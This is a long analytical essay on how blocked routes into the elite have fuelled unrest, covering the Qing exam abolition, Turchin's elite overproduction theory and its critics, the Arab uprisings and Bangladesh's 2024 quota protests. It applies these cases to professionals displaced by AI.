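One instrument was the number of small rivers. Counties usually formed around rivers, so a prefecture with more small rivers had more counties, and every county received some places in the exam quota. Qingzhou had 3.8 million people, 21 small rivers and 11 counties, while Xuzhou, with the same area, had 4 million people, 18 small rivers and 8 counties. As a result, Qingzhou had 51 places per million people and Xuzhou had 42. The other instrument was a prefecture's short-run change in exam success between 1368 and 1425, just before the government introduced quotas. A few brilliant students in those decades might have won their prefecture a larger quota for centuries without otherwise making rebellion there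 more likely five hundred years later.

The river instrument gives a larger effect, about 17 points for a doubling of the quota. Bai and Jia suggest that the simpler method understates the effect, perhaps because well-connected prefectures had both high quotas and better access to office after 1905. The larger estimate could also mean that rivers affected revolt in some other way, but Bai and Jia found no link between small rivers and transport, crops, floods or droughts.

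These checks are good evidence that the abolition pushed some people into revolutionary groups, but much weaker evidence that it brought down the dynasty. The method compares places that lost much with places that lost less, so it cannot measure a loss of faith in the regime everywhere. In *Bai and Jia*, a set of slides on an earlier draft, Lundqvist thought the abolition's total influence on revolutionary activity was probably even larger. She also warned that social mobility is hard to separate from general economic and political conditions.

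### Why people joined

There are four possible explanations for the link between quotas and revolution. Abolishing the exam might have signalled that the state was failing, angered the existing gentry, or blocked commoners who hoped to join the gentry. It might also have coincided with the spread of modern schooling and its radical ideas. Bai and Jia favour the explanation that commoners were blocked, and their evidence against the other three varies in strength.

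The evidence gives little support to the idea that people rebelled because the state looked weak. Tax revenue did not fall in high-quota provinces after 1905, and the effect was not concentrated in the prefectures that mattered most to the government. But the tax figures exist only for whole provinces, and a government can lose authority before it loses revenue.

The existing gentry also had reason to be angry, since they could no longer become officials by passing the higher exams. But the number of presented scholars and top officials that a prefecture had produced did not explain the effect of its quota. The gentry were few, and they could adapt by sending their sons abroad.

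Modern education contributed to the revolution. Chinese prefectures that sent more students to Japan, where about 90 percent of Chinese students abroad went, produced more revolutionaries. But this link was as strong before the exam was abolished as after, so it cannot explain why quotas began to matter in 1905.

There is more direct evidence for the role of blocked commoners. In 1904, prefectures with high quotas produced more newcomers to the political elite. By 1907, when a foreign education counted instead, this advantage had halved and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect on revolt was also stronger where people spoke the same dialect and could organise more easily. Hu Hanmin, one of the revolution's leaders, later asked who would have followed it if the exam had survived.

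Bai and Jia express the idea in a small model. The benefit that a commoner expects from joining a revolution is

others joining × ease of organising × (chance of rising after a revolution − chance of rising now) × gain from rising

and he joins if this exceeds his personal cost. Suppose that he gives himself a 20 percent chance of entering the elite after a revolution and a 14 percent chance under the old regime. The difference is 6 points. If the court abolishes the exam and his chance under the old regime falls to 2 percent, the difference becomes 18 points and his motive triples, although he has not lost any income. The prospect of upward mobility does the same work here as in Benabou and Ok's theory of voting, but in a country without elections the alternative to patience is revolt.

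Nobody knows how many of the 1,277 had been exam candidates, which is the weak point in this evidence. Records give their home prefectures but, for most of them, not their families or schooling. The median age in the Alliance was 24, about the age at which successful candidates passed the first level of the exam. That fits the theory, but members of almost any revolutionary movement would be about that age. Biographies survive for 63 of the Alliance's 106 leading members. Of those with only a traditional education, 12 joined before 1905 and 20 after, compared with 17 before and 14 after for those with some modern education. This shift toward traditionally educated members also fits the theory, but the numbers are small and leaders are not typical members.

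Bai and Jia also do not try to separate the effects of lost hope from those of wasted effort. In 1905, a man who had studied for fifteen years both lost his hope of rising and saw his effort wasted. But people born into a transfer economy might have little hope of rising without ever having spent years preparing to.

### Those who had already passed

The abolition also changed how the gentry treated their neighbours. *The Making of Bad Gentry* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes how local elites collected surtaxes, under state supervision, to pay for local public goods. Those caught in corruption could lose the right to compete for higher rank. After the exam was abolished, there was no higher rank to compete for, so local elites had less reason to be honest.

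Hao and colleagues found that prefectures where the gentry had enjoyed better prospects of promotion had more protests against local elites after the abolition. They treat these protests as a sign of worse conduct by the gentry, because they have no direct record of it. Some protests might instead have come from blocked commoners who now resented the gentry's position or found it easier to recruit followers. Still, the result fits well with Bai and Jia's. The existing gentry seem not to have joined the revolution in large numbers, but their conduct may have helped it by giving the people under them a reason to protest.

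The Northern Song government (960 to 1127) made exam scripts anonymous and stopped local officials from recommending candidates. In *Elite Capture, Meritocracy and Social Stability*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) compared prefectures that had prominent families, where favouritism was more likely, with prefectures that did not. Commoners' share of the successful candidates rose and unrest fell in the prefectures with prominent families. Opening a route into the elite therefore appears to have reduced unrest, which is consistent with the evidence that abolishing the exam in 1905 increased it.

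### A law degree instead of the classics

Like the exam candidates of 1905, a young lawyer or radiologist whose profession AI took over would have given up years of earnings to prepare for one kind of career, and would have skills of little use elsewhere. Both groups would have believed the contest was reasonably fair, which made failure tolerable as long as they could try again. Both might also see the children of the rich keep their own route into the elite, through study overseas in the Chinese case and inherited capital in an economy of AI companies.

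The suddenness of the loss may matter a great deal. When the court announced in January 1904 that it would phase out the exam over ten years, high-quota prefectures did not produce more revolutionaries that year. They did when the court abolished the exam abruptly in 1905. This is weak evidence that people accept a slow closure, because candidates in 1904 may have expected the court to change its mind, and they had no large revolutionary organisation to join until August 1905.

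That organisation is one of several reasons to doubt the parallel. Revolutionaries had been plotting against the Qing since the 1890s, often from abroad, so an angry candidate could find people who already had a plan. The dynasty had lost several wars, owed large indemnities to its enemies and belonged to the Manchu minority, which many Chinese resented. Ordinary subjects had few ways to object short of rebellion. In a rich democracy, displaced professionals could vote, sue, lobby and found parties, and a competent government could probably contain the few who turned to violence. There, the same grievance seems more likely to cause an electoral upheaval than a revolution.

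The Chinese response was also small. Two million men sat the lowest exam each time it was held, while the lists of revolutionaries contain 1,277 names. Many more people must have sympathised or fought, but very few of the disappointed candidates joined a national revolutionary organisation. The danger came from this small minority, who were later helped by events.

Who closes the route also matters. The Empress Dowager ended the exam by decree, so people knew whom to blame. In a market, the legal profession would close firm by firm as clients moved their work to AI, and a lawyer might blame her employer, the AI companies, or herself for choosing the wrong subject. The difference may be smaller in professions the state protects. An AI system cannot sign a prescription or argue in court until a legislature or regulator allows it, and the people who lost out would know who made that decision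 and when.

The Chinese case meets the first two conditions for applying to a transfer economy better than a dispute about pay would. The exam's main prize was rank, which people would still want if they lived on transfers. In Bai and Jia's model, a man's motive to revolt can also grow while his income stays the same. Hao and colleagues' mechanism is most likely to reappear during the transition, among inspectors, police officers and local officials who keep their posts but expect no promotion.

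It is less clear whether the motive would lead to revolt, because in the model people join a revolution only if it would improve their chances. Chinese revolutionaries could expect a republic to need officials, and a man of 24 could hope to become one. After a revolution in an economy run by AI, the new government could hand out government posts and company shares, but it could not give most lawyers and radiologists their careers back unless it also stopped using AI.

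## Elite overproduction: the theory, its formula and its critics

*Elite overproduction* is a state in which elite aspirants greatly outnumber elite positions. A society can reach it by abolishing the positions that ambitious people are competing for, as China's imperial court did, or by keeping those positions and producing ever more people who want them. The complexity scientist Peter Turchin has built a theory of political crises around this idea, including a formula for the pressure on a country. Many people now use the theory to explain recent American politics, and a few have applied it to AI, which could remove a large number of elite careers within years.

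### From Huntington to Turchin

Before the term "elite overproduction" existed, the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) that a country that modernises too fast educates more people than it can provide with middle-class lives. *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, Yascha Mounk's critique of Turchin, gives South Korea as the extreme case. Literacy there rose from 22 percent in 1945 to 88 percent in 1970, and by Huntington's count the law schools in 1960 produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb. Huntington thought discontented people were more dangerous the more schooling they had. Those with only a primary education caused frequent but minor unrest, those with a secondary or technical education planned coups, and university graduates prepared revolutions.

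Jack Goldstone, who later worked on the forecasting model for the Political Instability Task Force, extended the analysis to the rest of society in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991). *Linking “Micro” to “Macro” Models of State Breakdown to Improve Methods* (Turchin, Gavrilets and Goldstone, 2017) summarises the book's argument that population growth impoverished ordinary people, multiplied the elites and set them against one another, and ruined the state's finances. Goldstone used this to explain the English Civil War, the French Revolution and the breakdowns that struck nearly every important Eurasian empire in the seventeenth century. He compared revolutions to earthquakes, in which pressure builds over decades until a sudden event releases it. A theory of this kind can at best show when a country is vulnerable, but it cannot predict what will trigger a revolution.

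In *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, Turchin (2013) turned Goldstone's account into equations and applied them to the United States. The chain of causes begins when more people look for work than employers need, which makes wages grow more slowly than output. Turchin measures this with the *relative wage*, a typical worker's pay divided by output per person. He prefers it to the labour share because the labour share counts the pay of chief executives and corporate lawyers as labour income.

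The output that workers do not receive goes to the rich, and cheap labour also helps enterprising people become rich. In the American cities of the 1840s, a craftsman who could hire others at low wages had a good chance of becoming a manufacturer. As fortunes multiply, more people have the money or education to seek a high position. Upward mobility therefore helps to cause instability in Turchin's theory, although it was associated with stability in Houle's comparison of countries.

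After a time the elite grows faster than the income it shares. If half the population works, the average elite income, measured in multiples of output per person, is

(1 − half the relative wage) ÷ elite share of the population

If the relative wage is 1 and the elite is 1 percent of the population, the elite receives half of all output, and its average member gets 50 times output per person. If the relative wage falls to 0.8 while the elite doubles to 2 percent, its share of output rises to 60 percent, but its average member gets only 30 times output per person. Because a few members still do extremely well, many others fall far behind.

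The number of high offices does not grow as fast as the number of people who want them. Some of those who miss out become *counter-elites*, who turn against the existing order. In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, Turchin argues that popular discontent produces a revolution only if such people organise it. Meanwhile the state runs up debts and loses public trust, and it may lose control of the police and the army. Turchin's claim about counter-elites fits the Task Force's finding that uncompromising factions were a strong predictor of instability and economic grievances a weak one.

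### The formula

Goldstone proposed an index of these pressures, and Turchin changed some of its parts. The *political stress index* is

mass pressure × elite pressure × fiscal pressure

and each of the three is itself a product of things that a researcher can, in principle, measure.

| Factor | Measured parts, multiplied together |
|---|---|
| Mass pressure | Output per person ÷ typical wage; share of people living in cities; share of people aged 20 to 29 |
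| Elite pressure | Output per person ÷ average elite income; number of elites ÷ number of government posts |
| Fiscal pressure | Government debt ÷ yearly output; share of people who distrust the government |

The formula includes cities because crowds gather more easily there. It includes people in their twenties because a large group of them entering the labour market pushes down wages, and because young adults are easier to radicalise.

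If relative wages in a country halve over thirty years while the urban and youth shares of the population stay the same, mass pressure doubles. Suppose that over the same period the number of aspirants for each office rises by half and the relative income of the elite falls by a fifth. This multiplies elite pressure by 1.5 ÷ 0.8, or 1.875. If debt and distrust also each rise by a quarter, fiscal pressure is multiplied by about 1.56. Together these changes multiply political stress by about 5.9, although no single component more than doubles.

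The index has no natural unit, so it cannot show whether 5.9 times the old level is enough to bring down a government. Because the index multiplies its components, a country with no public debt also scores zero, however poor its people are and however bitterly its elites fight.

Researchers seldom know how many elites a country had in 1850 or even in 1980, so Turchin calculates the number from wages. In his equation, the elite's share of the population grows each year by

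a constant × (reference wage − relative wage) ÷ relative wage

Elite incomes are then calculated from wages and elite numbers. The first two factors of the index therefore depend largely on one series of wage data, and their rising together is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had been measured separately. *Political Stress Index of Poland* (Stachowiak and Pasek, 2024) points out that this method also counts elite numbers twice, once directly and once because they lower average elite income. Doubling the elite at constant wages therefore quadruples elite pressure.

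### How well has it predicted unrest?

Turchin's first case was the American Civil War, which began in 1861. He simulated four north-eastern states from 1790, where farmland filled up and people moved to the cities faster than the demand for labour grew. In the simulation, relative wages began to fall around 1820, the elite grew from about 1 percent to 2 percent by 1860, and political stress rose after 1840 and climbed steeply in the 1850s.

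The model's timing is right, but Turchin set some of its constants using features of the same data. The model also has no variable for slavery. It leaves out the states that seceded because Turchin thinks the main pressures arose in the North and the South was mostly on the defensive. Anyone who thinks the Civil War was about slavery must regard the match as partly luck. Mounk adds that riots and similar events in the northern states peaked between about 1825 and 1835 and then declined rapidly, when the model predicts they should have increased.

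For the modern United States, the equations imply that the elite roughly tripled relative to the population after 1980. Turchin checked this against the number of large fortunes. Between 1983 and 2007, the share of households worth more than $1 million in 1995 dollars rose from 2.9 to 6.3 percent, and the share worth more than $10 million rose from 0.08 to 0.40 percent. But the number of fortunes above a fixed threshold tends to grow in any country that gets richer, even if there are enough positions for the rich.

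Competition for office is closer to what the theory is about. Turchin reports that the number of candidates for Congress rose from 1,424 in 2000 to 2,205 in 2010. His table shows that most of the increase came in the 2010 election alone rather than gradually, since there were 1,545 candidates in 2008. The number fell back to 1,962 in 2012.

In 2010, Turchin warned in *Nature* that American society would soon be especially vulnerable to violent upheaval. He expected the pressure to keep growing until 2020, because the demand for labour had stagnated and the number of Americans in their twenties would not peak until 2017 or 2018. He added that a disaster on the scale of the Civil War was not inevitable, and that good policy might still prevent it.

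Supporters count the forecast as a success. Ortmans, Mazzeo and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability in the United Kingdom after 1960*, cite the Occupy Wall Street movement, the riots in Ferguson and Baltimore, and the election of Donald Trump. The protests of 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 then gave Turchin a reputation as a prophet, according to Compact's review of his book *End Times*. Stachowiak and Pasek also call the forecast correct, citing a 2020 assessment that Turchin himself wrote with Andrey Korotayev, one of Ortmans's co-authors.

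He deserves credit for publishing a date and a direction in advance, which few theorists of revolution do. It is harder to tell whether his prediction came true for the reasons he gave. He did not say how much unrest would confirm it. Ortmans and colleagues also show that the worldwide numbers of demonstrations, riots and general strikes rose sharply after the Arab Spring of 2011 and kept rising after unrest in the Arab countries had declined. Someone with no theory who predicted more unrest in the 2010s would therefore have been right about many countries. Ortmans and colleagues argue that free-market policies had built up the same pressures across the rich world, but they calculated the index only for Britain.

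Some of the events do not fit the mechanism either. Stachowiak and Pasek cite the unrest after the murder of George Floyd as an example of conflict over values and identity, which the index does not measure. Trump's election may have reflected the same discontent, but it was only an electoral upheaval.

Britain was a harder test, since Turchin had not designed the formula around British history. Ortmans and colleagues calculated the index for 1960 to 2015 and compared it with a database of strikes, riots, demonstrations and other political events. The index rose in time to predict the unrest of the 2010s, but it missed the large increase in unrest in the 1970s and 1980s and the large decline in the 1990s. They note that Turchin's American index also fails to show the upheaval of the 1960s and the calm that followed.

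Mass pressure alone tracked British unrest fairly well, with a delay of about three years, so Ortmans and colleagues tried weighting the factors differently. The best-fitting version they show cubes mass pressure, takes roughly the square root of elite pressure, and takes the fifth root of fiscal pressure. With these weights, stress in the imaginary country above rises to about 12 times its starting level instead of 5.9 times, and the halving of relative wages accounts for a factor of eight. A good fit is not surprising with three adjustable weights and only one country. But if the weights are meaningful, elite overproduction had much less to do with British unrest than ordinary people's wages did.

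For Poland, Stachowiak and Pasek first used official data since the 1990s on managers, doctors, lawyers, professors and other elite groups, and found no sign of an approaching crisis. They then extended the analysis back to 1950, which required calculating the size of the elite from wages, as Turchin does. The index rose steeply between 1970 and 1990 and peaked as communism fell, a close match with events. But the same calculation put an implausible 93 percent of Poles in the elite around 1990.

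The equation allows this because it sets no upper limit on the size of the elite, and under other conditions it can make that size negative. The result also depends heavily on the constant, which Turchin sets at 0.002 for one period and 0.1 for another. If the reference wage is 1 and the relative wage stays at 0.5, the larger constant makes the elite grow by ten percentage points a year and include everybody within a decade, while the smaller one makes it grow by 0.2 points a year. The units may be part of the problem, because Turchin uses the larger constant for modern America, where his figures express elite numbers relative to their pre-war average.

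Stachowiak and Pasek suggest keeping the equation but using it to describe resentment that builds up when wages lag behind output. This reading fits communist Poland better, because low pay there could not turn workers into factory owners but could make them angrier each year. It also means that elite overproduction no longer helps explain the one crisis that the index matched so well.

Turchin (2026) stands by his theory in *America at 250*, an essay for the Fourth of July that divides American history into two long cycles. Conditions were best around 1820 and 1950, when workers' pay was high relative to output, and he judges that the danger of serious violence is now high. Wages, life expectancy, height, inequality and polarisation in Congress all follow roughly the same curve, though some turn a decade or two after others. Most of the data end around 2010 and were also the basis of his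 forecast that year, so the essay explains his reasoning but adds little new evidence. Two cycles in one country are also weak evidence for a general law.

### Who counts as elite?

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, reviewing Turchin's book in the *New York Times*, objected that Turchin finds elite overproduction in so many periods because he defines the elite flexibly, sometimes as the richest 1 percent, sometimes as the richest tenth and sometimes as any professional with a degree. Mounk, who quotes the review, argues that the theory sounds plausible only because it shifts between two claims.

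Mounk thinks the claim that too many Americans are seeking prosperity is false, since the median household income of Americans with a bachelor's degree is $117,600, compared with $80,610 for all households. He accepts the other claim, that too many people are seeking rare positions, such as a seat in Congress, a professorship or fame as a novelist. But he says this has always been true, and that those who fail can still earn a good living in advertising or university administration. He also thinks the theory is about the wrong people. Trump's allies Steve Bannon and Kash Patel have little in common with a historian who cannot find an academic job, and most of the voters who newly supported Trump were working-class.

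Turchin's paper with Goldstone does define elites, as the small part of the population that concentrates coercive, economic, administrative and ideological power in its hands. That definition is reasonable, but not everyone with a degree or a million dollars fits it. The Niskanen Center's *Are We Overproducing Elites and Instability* offers a second reply, describing the American ruling class as a coalition of the wealthy and the credentialed and arguing that the country overproduces both. The number of people worth at least $10 million grew tenfold between 1980 and the 2010s, and some of them, including Trump and Michael Bloomberg, wanted political office.

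This answers Mounk's point about the failed historian, because a counter-elite can consist of rich outsiders. Working-class support for Trump also fits the theory, which predicts that ambitious outsiders will recruit people whose wages have stagnated. But the reply makes Fukuyama's problem worse. If a growing number of either fortunes or degrees counts as overproduction, almost every successful modern economy overproduces elites, including many that remain peaceful.

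The choice of evidence raises a similar difficulty. In 1992 the economist Timur Kuran wrote that Goldstone's book blurred explanation and prediction, because facts that fit an event stand out once it has happened. Hindsight could easily influence Turchin's work too. He has followed about fifty indicators of American history, and when the turning points in his wage model came several years too early, he added a five-year delay to match the data. There were reasons for the delay, such as labour contracts that run for years, and the model then also reproduced smaller rises and falls that he had not tried to match. But this method cannot show whether the index would predict events. The Task Force's model, by contrast, did well in a test that used only data from before the events it had to predict.

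In a rival model of four countries, trouble comes from a shrinking working-age population, which leaves too few workers to support everyone else. Its most likely scenario is a spending crisis in China and social tensions in the other three countries. Turchin's model starts instead with too many workers for the available jobs. AI would make that surplus far worse, but it would ease a shortage of workers by producing output without them.

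The index is therefore more useful as a list of pressures to watch than as a measure. The Task Force's work independently supports the claim that discontented people become dangerous when ambitious outsiders lead them. The evidence that a surplus of aspirants creates those outsiders is weaker, and the best of it may come from the Chinese exam rather than the index.

### The formula without wages

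The index as Turchin wrote it breaks down in a transfer economy. Its mass pressure term contains output per person divided by the typical wage, so it grows without limit as wages approach zero. If AI cut the relative wage by 99 percent, mass pressure would rise a hundredfold, even if the state paid everybody twice their old salary.

The equation for elite numbers fails more badly. With a relative wage of 0.01, it would put the whole population into the elite in about five years with Turchin's smaller constant, and in about five weeks with the larger one. The reasoning behind the equation also stops applying. Low wages created new fortunes because an ambitious craftsman could hire cheap workers, but he would lose that advantage in an economy that needs no workers. During the transition, cheap AI might create new fortunes in a similar way by letting one person run a company that once needed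 fifty. Later, profits would probably go to whoever owned the computing power, and a few fortunes could grow enormously without becoming more numerous.

The formula's measure of fiscal pressure could instead understate the risk. A state that owned a large share of the AI companies might have no debt, and the formula would then give it a stress of zero. But if most people's income came from the state budget, a fiscal crisis would be more dangerous than it is today, because a spending cut would reduce the income of nearly the whole population at once.

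A usable index would replace the wage with income from all sources, and Turchin's 2013 paper contains most of what this requires. He notes that in a command economy such as the Soviet Union, planners decide what part of output people may consume. Supply and demand do not set wages there, but incomes can still rise with output. Under slavery, the owners decide how much the slaves consume, and economic growth has no effect on that amount because nobody expects slaves to share in the growth.

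A transfer fund that paid out a fixed share of national output would keep mass pressure constant however rich the country became, but an allowance that only kept up with prices would let it rise as output per person grew. If output per person grew by 10 percent a year, the allowance would lose half its value relative to output in about seven years, and mass pressure would double even though people could buy as much as before. Whether that made them angry would depend on whether they compared their income with the country's wealth or with their own past income. Stachowiak and Pasek's version of the theory assumes that they would compare it with the country's wealth, and implies that their anger would accumulate.

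Turchin adds that when slaves were scarce, owners had a reason to spend more on keeping them alive. The owners of an AI economy would have no such economic reason to support people whose work they did not need, so any reason would have to be moral or political.

### Which positions would stay scarce

The remaining part of the formula, the number of aspirants for each position, does not depend on wages. AI could raise it without adding aspirants by removing positions, as the Chinese court did in 1905. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2025) applies Turchin's theory to this possibility and warns that a collapse of elite employment could be politically catastrophic for the United States.

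The most exposed positions are those that pay well because few people have the necessary skill, including most of the upper ranks of law, medicine, finance, engineering and research. If AI did this work better and more cheaply, patients and clients would gain, but the positions would lose their income and much of their standing. Mounk thinks the disappointed do little harm because they can earn a good salary in another line of work. That reassurance would lose its force in a transfer economy, where there would be hardly any other work. The disappointed would still have an income, so they would resemble South Korea's unemployed lawyers of 1960 in their careers but not in their living standards.

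Turchin's measure of competition for office could mislead in an AI transition, because it uses the number of government employees as a stand-in for elite positions. If AI halved the civil service, the measure would double, even though most of the lost jobs would be clerical and the high offices would remain. A country needs only one president and one set of ministers, and legislatures have a fixed number of seats, so political office would stay scarce unless people chose to hand government over to AI.

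More people might also want political office. In 2010, the busiest year in Turchin's table, 1,897 people ran for the 435 seats in the House of Representatives, a little over four for each seat. If one American adult in ten thousand ran, there would be about sixty for each seat. But most people on an allowance could not afford a serious campaign. The cost of winning a House seat, adjusted for inflation, more than doubled between the 1980s and 2012. If that trend continued, mostly the rich and those they sponsored would compete.

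Today an ambitious person can hope to acquire capital by earning and saving, or by founding a company. Without salaries, most people could acquire a large share of the economy only through inheritance, marriage, luck or political redistribution. Anyone who wanted to become an owner would thus have a reason to go into politics. Whoever controlled the government would also decide the size of everyone's allowance. Turchin's formula includes the number of competitors for each office but not the value of the office, which might increase much more than the number of competitors in a transfer economy.

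Fame depends on attention, which AI cannot multiply, though people can divide it in more ways. A town can have its own chess champion, and an online community can have celebrities whom nobody else has heard of. A society can therefore create some new positions as well as new aspirants. Such positions would probably satisfy people who want recognition more readily than people who want power.

Elite overproduction would ease over time, because aspirants have to prepare. A student will not spend seven years training as a surgeon if no hospital will ever need one, so the supply of disappointed surgeons would dry up within a generation. Restricting access to university could speed this up, but Turchin opposed doing so in *Le Monde* in October 2026. The largest surplus would come during the transition, when people who had already trained lost their positions at the same time. Afterward, the aspirants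 would mainly be people who wanted to govern and heirs who wanted more than their relatives had left them. There would be fewer of them, but dynasties have often fallen to such rivals.

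## Graduates without the jobs they trained for

Most people who go to university want a secure job as a teacher, an engineer or a civil servant, rather than political power or great wealth. In many countries, the number of graduates has grown faster than the number of such jobs. These graduates far outnumber the counter-elites in Turchin's theory. If they can destabilize a government, AI could cause political trouble without displacing anybody near the top of society.

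### Why an unused degree might lead to protest

In *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution* (2012), the economists Campante and Chor argue that people can use their schooling either at work or in politics. Someone who has learned to write clearly and manage people is useful to both an employer and a protest movement. How she divides her time between them depends partly on what employers will pay. An engineer who earns $100 a day gives up $100 to spend a day at a demonstration. If she can only find work driving a taxi for $20 a day, she gives up $20, and she is still as good an organiser as before.

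A slump should therefore affect educated people's behaviour more. If it halves everyone's pay, the engineer loses $50 less in wages by protesting for a day, while a labourer who used to earn $20 loses only $10 less. The argument applies mainly to activities that take a lot of time, such as demonstrations and occupations. Voting takes so little time that wages should hardly matter.

Campante and Chor accept that grievances matter too. In a poll of Egyptians in April 2011, soon after President Hosni Mubarak resigned, 28 percent said they had joined the protests. Of those, 64 percent gave low living standards or a lack of jobs as their main reason, and 19 percent gave a lack of democracy. But angry people often stay at home. Educated people are more likely to protest, even if they are no angrier than anyone else, partly because they give up little by doing so.

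Graduates who can't find the jobs they trained for may well be angrier than workers who lose their jobs, since years of study lead people to expect a certain kind of life. They also tend to know others with the same complaint. A shop assistant who loses her job may have little contact with others in her position, whereas thousands of students who sit the same exam or graduate in the same year face a shortage of jobs together, often on one campus.

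### The Arab uprisings

Of the twenty countries where average schooling rose most between 1980 and 2010, eight belonged to the Arab League, including Tunisia, Egypt and Libya. Jobs did not grow as fast as schooling. Unemployment in the late 2000s was above the world median in Tunisia, Egypt and Yemen, and all three had uprisings in 2011. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had also expanded schooling, but most people there who wanted work had it, and neither country had mass protests. Both also had oil money to distribute, so the comparison cannot show whether jobs or payments prevented protests.

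Egypt seems to have rewarded advanced education especially poorly. Egyptians with some college education who moved to the United States earned more than 13 times as much as similar people who stayed, compared with ten times for those with secondary schooling or less. In Jordan, where the protests were milder, college-educated emigrants gained slightly less than those with secondary schooling. Mohamed Bouazizi, the Tunisian street vendor whose self-immolation in December 2010 began the uprisings, was not an unemployed graduate, though many people believed he was. Campante and Chor take the popularity of this rumour as a sign of how common complaints about graduate unemployment were.

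Survey data from 40 countries fit the theory. People with at least some secondary education were more willing to demonstrate in countries where schooling had expanded quickly, but only where unemployment was also high. Voting showed no such clear pattern. The companion paper, *The People Want the Fall of the Regime*, combines data on individuals and countries and also links protest to rising education without matching economic gains. Education was most strongly associated with protest among people who earned less than others with similar schooling and backgrounds.

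Campante and Chor also looked at changes of national leader from 1990 to 2009, comparing each country with itself over time. Rising schooling predicted a change of leader only in combination with high unemployment. A rise in unemployment of about six percentage points was associated with a roughly 36 percent increase in the probability of a change, and about three-tenths of that increase came from the combination with schooling. They advise against relying on the exact figures and say that the causal link needs more work. The results are weak evidence about revolutions because the measure counts a prime minister who loses an ordinary election the same way as a dictator who flees.

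Most countries with the same two conditions had no uprising. Of 19 such countries outside the Middle East, 13 changed their leader between 2005 and 2009, compared with two of eight in the Middle East. The 19 countries scored about 8.3 out of 10 for democracy on average, and the eight scored 1.1. Campante and Chor suggest that elections gave people an outlet for discontent that Arab governments had suppressed. If so, unemployed graduates in a rich democracy would be more likely to vote out a government than to overthrow the state.

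Kazakhstan was the only country outside the Middle East that combined the two conditions with a similarly low democracy score, and Campante and Chor wrote that instability there would not shock them. Ten years later, in January 2022, unrest in Kazakhstan killed more than 200 people, though a rise in fuel prices set it off. Campante and Chor also warned that China might become less stable if its economy did not create enough jobs for graduates. China's official youth unemployment rate passed 20 percent in 2023 without a revolt, which suggests that a strong enough state can contain this pressure for years.

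### Large young generations

Another explanation for the uprisings is that the Arab world had an unusually large number of young people. The political scientist Henrik Urdal tested whether large youth populations make conflict more likely in *A Clash of Generations?* (2006), using data from 1950 to 2000. Each additional percentage point in the share of adults who were aged 15 to 24 raised the risk of armed conflict by more than 4 percent. Urdal's explanation overlaps with Campante and Chor's, because a large generation crowds the job market and supplies many recruits who have little to lose.

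The Arab uprisings fit the idea only with an older age group. Between 1980 and 2010, the share of people aged 15 to 24 rose a good deal in Egypt, Syria and Yemen but fell in Tunisia, where the uprisings began. The share aged 25 to 39 rose considerably in every country that had a major uprising. Campante and Chor see this as support for their theory, because people aged 25 to 39 depend more on the job market than teenagers do and have no obvious reason to be angrier. But they turned to the older group after the younger one didn't fit, so the result needs testing on other uprisings.

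The finding matters for the timing of unrest in an AI transition, because people who fail to find a career at 22 may be more of a political risk ten years later, when they no longer believe they will find one.

### More schooling, less war

The best-educated countries are among the most peaceful, which suggests that schooling does not make unrest more likely in general. Østby and Urdal (2011) reviewed the statistical literature in *Education and Civil Conflict* and found that higher average schooling generally goes with less civil war. One likely reason is that educated people usually have better jobs, and so more to lose by fighting.

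*Polarized education levels and civil unrest* (Canavire-Bacarreza, Cotton and colleagues, 2019) compared 144 countries on a World Bank index of political instability. Each additional year of average schooling was associated with a score about a sixth of a standard deviation lower. Among countries with similar incomes and populations, the difference almost vanished. Schooling might make a country more stable by making it richer, or rich countries might be more stable and also able to afford more schools.

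Canavire-Bacarreza and colleagues were more interested in how unequally people are educated. They divided the population aged 25 to 60 into four levels, from no schooling to a completed degree, and calculated

polarisation = 1 − (4/9) × (a + b + c)

where a, b and c describe the three boundaries between neighbouring levels. For each boundary, they take the share of people below it, find its distance from one half, and raise that distance to the power 0.42. The index is 0 if everyone has the same education and 1 if half the people have no schooling and the other half have degrees.

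More education can move the index either way. Suppose 40 percent of a country's people have no schooling, 30 percent have finished primary school, 20 percent secondary school and 10 percent university. The index is 0.30. If the shares change to 30, 20, 30 and 20 percent, people are better educated on average, but the index rises to 0.50.

A polarisation score 0.1 higher was associated with about a quarter of a standard deviation more instability, even with controls for income, democracy and ethnic divisions. Within the same country over time, it was also associated with about 17 more domestic terrorist attacks, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Civil conflict and civil war were also more common in polarised countries.

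This is evidence for a different mechanism from Campante and Chor's. In the model behind the index, educated and uneducated people compete for power because they want different policies, and the conflict doesn't depend on unemployment. That model would be a poor guide to the countries leading in AI, where almost everyone has had some schooling. Together, the studies suggest that education makes civil war less likely where it leads to good jobs, and protest more likely where it does not.

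### Bangladesh, 2024

In Bangladesh, a dispute about graduate jobs led to the fall of a government within weeks. For decades the state had reserved 30 percent of civil service posts for veterans of the 1971 war of independence and, later, their children and grandchildren. Another 26 percent went to women, particular districts, ethnic minorities and disabled people. After students protested against these quotas in 2018, the government abolished them for the better posts. On 5 June 2024 the High Court ruled the abolition illegal.

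Government jobs were among the few secure careers open to graduates. In the official survey for 2022, about 12 percent of graduates were unemployed, compared with less than 4 percent of the whole labour force. According to news agencies, some 400,000 graduates competed each year for about 3,000 civil service posts. A candidate in no protected group therefore had roughly one chance in 300 with the quotas and would have had one in 130 without them, so nearly all the protesters would have failed either way.

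Perhaps they overestimated their chances, as many candidates for China's imperial exam must have done. They also thought the rule was unfair. The ruling party, the Awami League, had led the independence movement, so many students saw the veterans' quota as a way to give posts to its supporters. The driver in Hirschman and Rothschild's example suspects foul play in the same way when only the other lane moves.

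The protests began in earnest on 1 July. Two weeks later Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina appeared to compare the students to the descendants of wartime collaborators, and members of her party's student wing attacked them. Police shot protesters, and the government cut off the internet and imposed a curfew. On 21 July the Supreme Court reduced the share of reserved posts to 7 percent, which gave the students most of what they had asked for.

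The movement grew anyway, because its main demands were now justice for the dead and Hasina's resignation. Workers and parents joined the students. On 5 August, crowds marched on the capital, the army was unwilling to fire on them, and Hasina fled to India. The UN human rights office estimated in 2025 that as many as 1,400 people had died, most of them shot by security forces.

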